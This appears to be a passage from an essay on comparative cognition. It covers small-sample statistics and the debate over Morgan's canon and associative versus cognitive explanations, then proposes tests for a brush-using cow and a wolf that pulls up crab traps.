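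*p*³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.29

Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 29 per cent, and three failures out of three with a rate as high as about 71 per cent.

| Animals tested, all successful | Lowest success rate in the 95% interval |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |

This matters less if the claim is only that some pigeon can do it. One animal is enough to show that, provided luck and hidden help can't explain its success. *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use* reports that one kea and one New Caledonian crow mastered all four ways of getting food from a box. Their success shows that an individual of each species can do this, but not that a typical kea or crow would.

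An animal that passes a test others fail may have been lucky. If each animal has a 5 per cent chance of passing by guessing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Researchers should therefore test the successful animal again on new trials.

Many trials with a few animals can't replace a larger sample. Suppose four birds each make 20 choices between two objects. One bird is right every time and the others are right ten times each, for a total of 50 out of 80. If all four birds were guessing, they would reach that total less than 2 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only the total might conclude that the species can do the task, although three of the birds performed at chance.

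The intervals also assume that researchers choose animals at random, which they rarely do. Russell and colleagues tested monkeys that entered the test compartment voluntarily, which may favour bold or hungry ones. All but the two youngest capuchins had taken part in earlier studies. None of those tasks resembled the tube with rods, but the monkeys may have learned general lessons, such as that handling a strange apparatus can bring rewards. When the same few animals appear in many papers, the results depend heavily on those individuals.

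Repeating an experiment with the same animals can show whether a result is reliable for them, but finding out whether it holds for the species requires new animals, preferably in another laboratory. Small repeat studies can easily make a real result look unreliable. If 60 per cent of crows can solve a problem, three new crows will all solve it only about 22 per cent of the time. A failed repeat may also be due more to the procedure than to the animal. Cook and Fowler's first pigeon failed because they had left out part of the original training.

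### Who has to prove what?

Results often fit both an associative explanation and a more demanding one, and many researchers then accept the associative one by default. The main argument for this default is that animals certainly learn by association. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, cites evidence of such learning from every major group of vertebrates and from insects, molluscs and flatworms. Reasoning may also require a larger brain, which uses more energy, and it may seldom evolve where association already works well.

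Morgan's canon seems to support this default, but the philosopher Elliott Sober found a flaw in Morgan's justification for the canon. Morgan thought that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one, but not the reverse, which would make the lower faculty the safer guess. Sober pointed out that Morgan's own account of how faculties vary between species allowed either to occur without the other.

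The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued that evolutionary considerations can support an associative explanation for one animal and a more demanding explanation for another, so they can't justify a rule for all animals. A large brain, a complicated social life or a close relative that reasons can each make reasoning more likely in a species.

Simplicity doesn't justify the canon either. *Morgan's Canon* notes that people have often wrongly equated the canon with Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary. Morgan thought the higher explanation was often the simpler one, since it is easy to imagine an animal thinking as we do. Sober showed that a higher explanation can need fewer adjustable quantities. For example, it may take ten separate associations to explain what an animal does in ten situations, when a single idea would cover them all.

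Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, observes that the principle still has a strong hold on the field despite these criticisms. His alternative is to prefer neither explanation until the evidence favours one. This seems right as a rule for drawing conclusions, although a researcher may still reasonably think one explanation more likely before the experiment. If there are only two candidates, the odds change as follows:

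odds after = odds before × (probability of the result under association ÷ probability under understanding)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks association is four times as likely as understanding. If both explanations predict the result equally well, the odds stay at four to one. If the result had a 10 per cent chance under association and a 90 per cent chance under understanding, the odds fall to about 0.44 to one, giving understanding a probability of about 69 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how someone can start out favouring association and still change their mind when the evidence favours understanding.

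### Paper rustling or kindness

Heyes similarly treats associative learning as a possible explanation in every case but never as the default. Her main example is an experiment that Victoria Horner, who had also run the transparent-box test, conducted with three colleagues. Six female chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought a slice of banana each for the chooser and her neighbour, while the other brought a slice only for the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often, but picked at random when there was no neighbour. Horner's team took this as evidence that the chimpanzees were sensitive to the needs of others.

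Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. The chimpanzees had heard rustling just before eating, so the sound might have become a conditioned reinforcer. A shared reward produced the rustling twice, so the chimpanzees might have chosen that option for the sound, without caring whether the neighbour ate.

If the chimpanzees cared about their neighbours, they would probably favour relatives and friends, whereas the rustling would be equally attractive whoever made it. Horner's team had looked for such favouritism and found none. Heyes counts this in favour of association, but with only six choosers the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference. She suggests a better test, in which the chimpanzee hears the rustling but can see that her neighbour is not unwrapping or eating anything. If the chimpanzee still prefers the token that produces the sound, kindness is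 a poor explanation for the choice.

Halina (2015) argues in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that sceptics who propose a hidden cue or association also need some independent evidence that it affects the animal. In this case, a researcher could check whether chimpanzees will work just to hear the paper. Without this requirement, sceptics can propose another association after every experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* reports the related complaint that animal researchers must meet a higher standard than researchers who study people.

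In a 2010 paper, Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, defended deflationary explanations and objected to treating them as "killjoys" that spoil an interesting discovery (abstract in Improbable Research's *Psychology*, 2010). Biology is full of simple processes that produce complex results, and finding one behind an impressive act is itself a discovery. Such a process doesn't necessarily set animals apart from people. Heyes cites evidence that associative learning contributes to human judgements about causes and to performance on intelligence tests.

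### When an explanation fits everything

Buckner, in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, doubts the assumption behind this dispute that an explanation must be either associative or cognitive, because some recent models meet the usual criteria for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts Shettleworth's broad definition of cognition, which covers any mechanism for acquiring, processing, storing and acting on information. Associative learning fits this definition, and crows that choose a tool for an unseen problem may be combining associative learning with memory.

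Working scientists may distinguish association from cognition less sharply than their critics suppose. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists in *Morgan’s canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the respondents did not seem to think that the canon was about choosing between the two.

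More powerful associative models are harder to rule out. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a sufficiently powerful form of associative learning can explain the results of standard tests of causal reasoning. An animal with this ability could learn about new combinations of sights and actions and build further learning on them. If researchers must reject every such model before crediting an animal with causal reasoning, they may never reach that conclusion.

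A model that can fit any result also gains little support from fitting one. If its settings allow ten different results, all equally likely in advance, it gave the actual result only a 10 per cent chance, however well it matches after someone has adjusted the settings. A model that predicted only that result could much more easily have been wrong, so the match is stronger evidence for it. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the settings with one experiment and using them unchanged to predict another.

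*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* recommends comparing errors, biases and limits rather than focusing on success. Two animals may both get the food but make different mistakes when the task changes. For example, the crows' mistakes with crossed strings showed more about how they chose than their successes with straight ones.

Associative learning has some characteristic patterns, including one that psychologists call blocking. If a light already predicts food perfectly, an animal usually learns little about a noise that researchers later add to the light. Blocking follows from the learning rule used for the rats that followed companions, because the food the animal expects no longer differs from the food it gets. Yet Heyes accepts that people can show the same pattern by reasoning that the noise adds no information. Researchers therefore need to compare several patterns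 before they can identify the process with much confidence.

### The cow with a brush

Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow in Austria, scratches herself with objects she holds in her mouth. The biologists Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg reported in January 2026 that she uses the two ends of a brush for different purposes. *We Didn't Even Think About Looking* (Leslie, 2026) describes 70 trials over seven sessions in which Osuna-Mascaró gave Veronika a deck brush. She scratched her back and other tough areas with the bristles, and used the smooth handle on her udder and belly. She had to choose which end to use before gripping the brush, because she couldn't adjust it once it was between her jaws.

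DW's *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026) reports that Veronika used the bristled end 2.5 times as often as the handle, or about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers first thought her use of the handle was a mistake, and 404 Media's *Scientists Discovered a Cow That Uses Tools Like a Chimpanzee* also describes the switching between ends as unexpected. My Modern Met's *Scientists Discover Cow Using Tools and It’s Redefining What We Know* cites a statistical test showing that such a strong association between the end used and the body area would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Even so, a pattern that researchers notice in their own data needs checking on new trials.

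That test shows that the cow used particular ends of the brush on particular areas of her body, but not whether she chose the end or the area first. She might have picked up the brush by either end and then used it wherever it felt best. However, Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that she changed her grip in anticipation of the result. A stronger test would be to make one area itch before she picked up the brush. If she then took hold of the appropriate end, she must have chosen it for that area.

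Even Veronika's choice of grip would fit a reward history. She began clumsily with fallen branches when she was about three, and her owner later gave her sticks and rakes. She therefore had around ten years of practice, and scratching the right place brought immediate relief. Bristles presumably hurt her udder, which would discourage her from using them there. She could have learned to use one grip for an itchy back and another for an itchy belly without knowing what makes each end suitable.

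Nobody recorded how the cow began using sticks, and in Science News Explores' *This tool-using cow stunned scientists with her smarts*, Osuna-Mascaró says he does not know how she discovered that she could. Cows normally rub against trees and rocks, so a cow with a branch in her mouth might easily have scratched herself by accident. She may also have copied people, who had scratched her back, but there is no evidence that she learned from watching them use a tool.

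A useful transfer test would be to give the cow a tool with a soft pad where the bristles normally are and stiff bristles on the handle, and let her feel both ends. If she relies on the tool's familiar shape, she should then put the bristled handle to her belly, but if she has learned how the textures feel, she should use the soft pad there on her first attempt. Using the pad would still not require much knowledge of causes, but it would show that she had learned more than two fixed grips.

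Roth reports in *Watch Veronika the brown cow pick up a rake to scratch herself* (2026) that Robert Shumaker, co-author of a standard book on animal tools, agrees that Veronika's behaviour counts as tool use. Whether she understands the tool is a separate question. In Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use* (2026), the animal behaviour researcher Christian Nawroth notes that a single animal can show what cattle are capable of but not how common the ability is. Online videos of other cattle scratching themselves with objects don't show how common it is either, because people post the successes, just as cat owners wrote to Romanes about the latches their cats had opened.

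### The wolf and the crab trap

The wolf's behaviour is harder to assess because the evidence is a three-minute episode on film. On the coast of British Columbia, Guardians from the Haíɫzaqv Nation set baited traps to control invasive crabs, and something kept damaging them. Artelle and Paquet (2025), in *Potential Tool Use by Wolves (Canis lupus)*, describe what a remote camera recorded in May 2024. A wolf came out of the water with a trap's buoy in her mouth and carried it up the beach. She went back for the line and pulled it until the trap began to emerge, then returned and pulled again. She carried the trap to shallower water, tore the netting, removed the bait cup and ate the bait.

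Artelle and Paquet suggest she understood how the buoy, line and hidden trap were connected. They argue that some causal understanding may be the simplest explanation when an animal performs several steps repeatedly and efficiently. But repeated reward also makes animals efficient, and the film doesn't show her first attempt. They themselves think her speed and the other damaged traps nearby suggest previous experience.

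Her persistence before the trap came into view is more interesting because, unlike the crows that gave up when they could not see the meat, she went back for the line while the trap was still under water. However, those crows had never tried the task with the meat hidden, and she may have pulled up many traps before. A well-practised habit could have kept her pulling until the trap appeared.

The changing tide could have let the wolf learn in stages, as Artelle and Paquet recognise. Many traps were exposed at low tide, when a wolf could tear them open without pulling anything. It might then have learned to drag traps from shallow water, and later from deeper water. Each stage would add only a little to what already worked, as in the bumblebees' string-pulling training. The damage began in 2023, the year the Guardians added sea lion to the herring they used as bait. The richer bait may have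 made the traps more attractive, though the timing could be a coincidence.

In February 2025 a camera filmed a different wolf pulling the line of a partly submerged trap. This fits learning in stages, but it doesn't show that either wolf learned that way. The second wolf might have learned from the first, or each might have learned alone. The wolves seem less likely to have copied the Guardians, who lift the traps straight up into boats.

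Researchers could test whether a wolf knows what the line is for by letting it see two lines at low tide, one tied to a baited trap and the other to a bare weight. They would swap the positions between tests and record which buoy the wolf fetched after the water had covered the trap and the weight. To choose correctly, the wolf would have to remember a connection it could no longer see, although it might still know only that this arrangement leads to food. The test would also reward wolves for raiding traps, which the Guardians are trying to prevent. A more practical first step would be to put cameras on new traps from the day they go into the water and record whether each wolf starts with the exposed ones.
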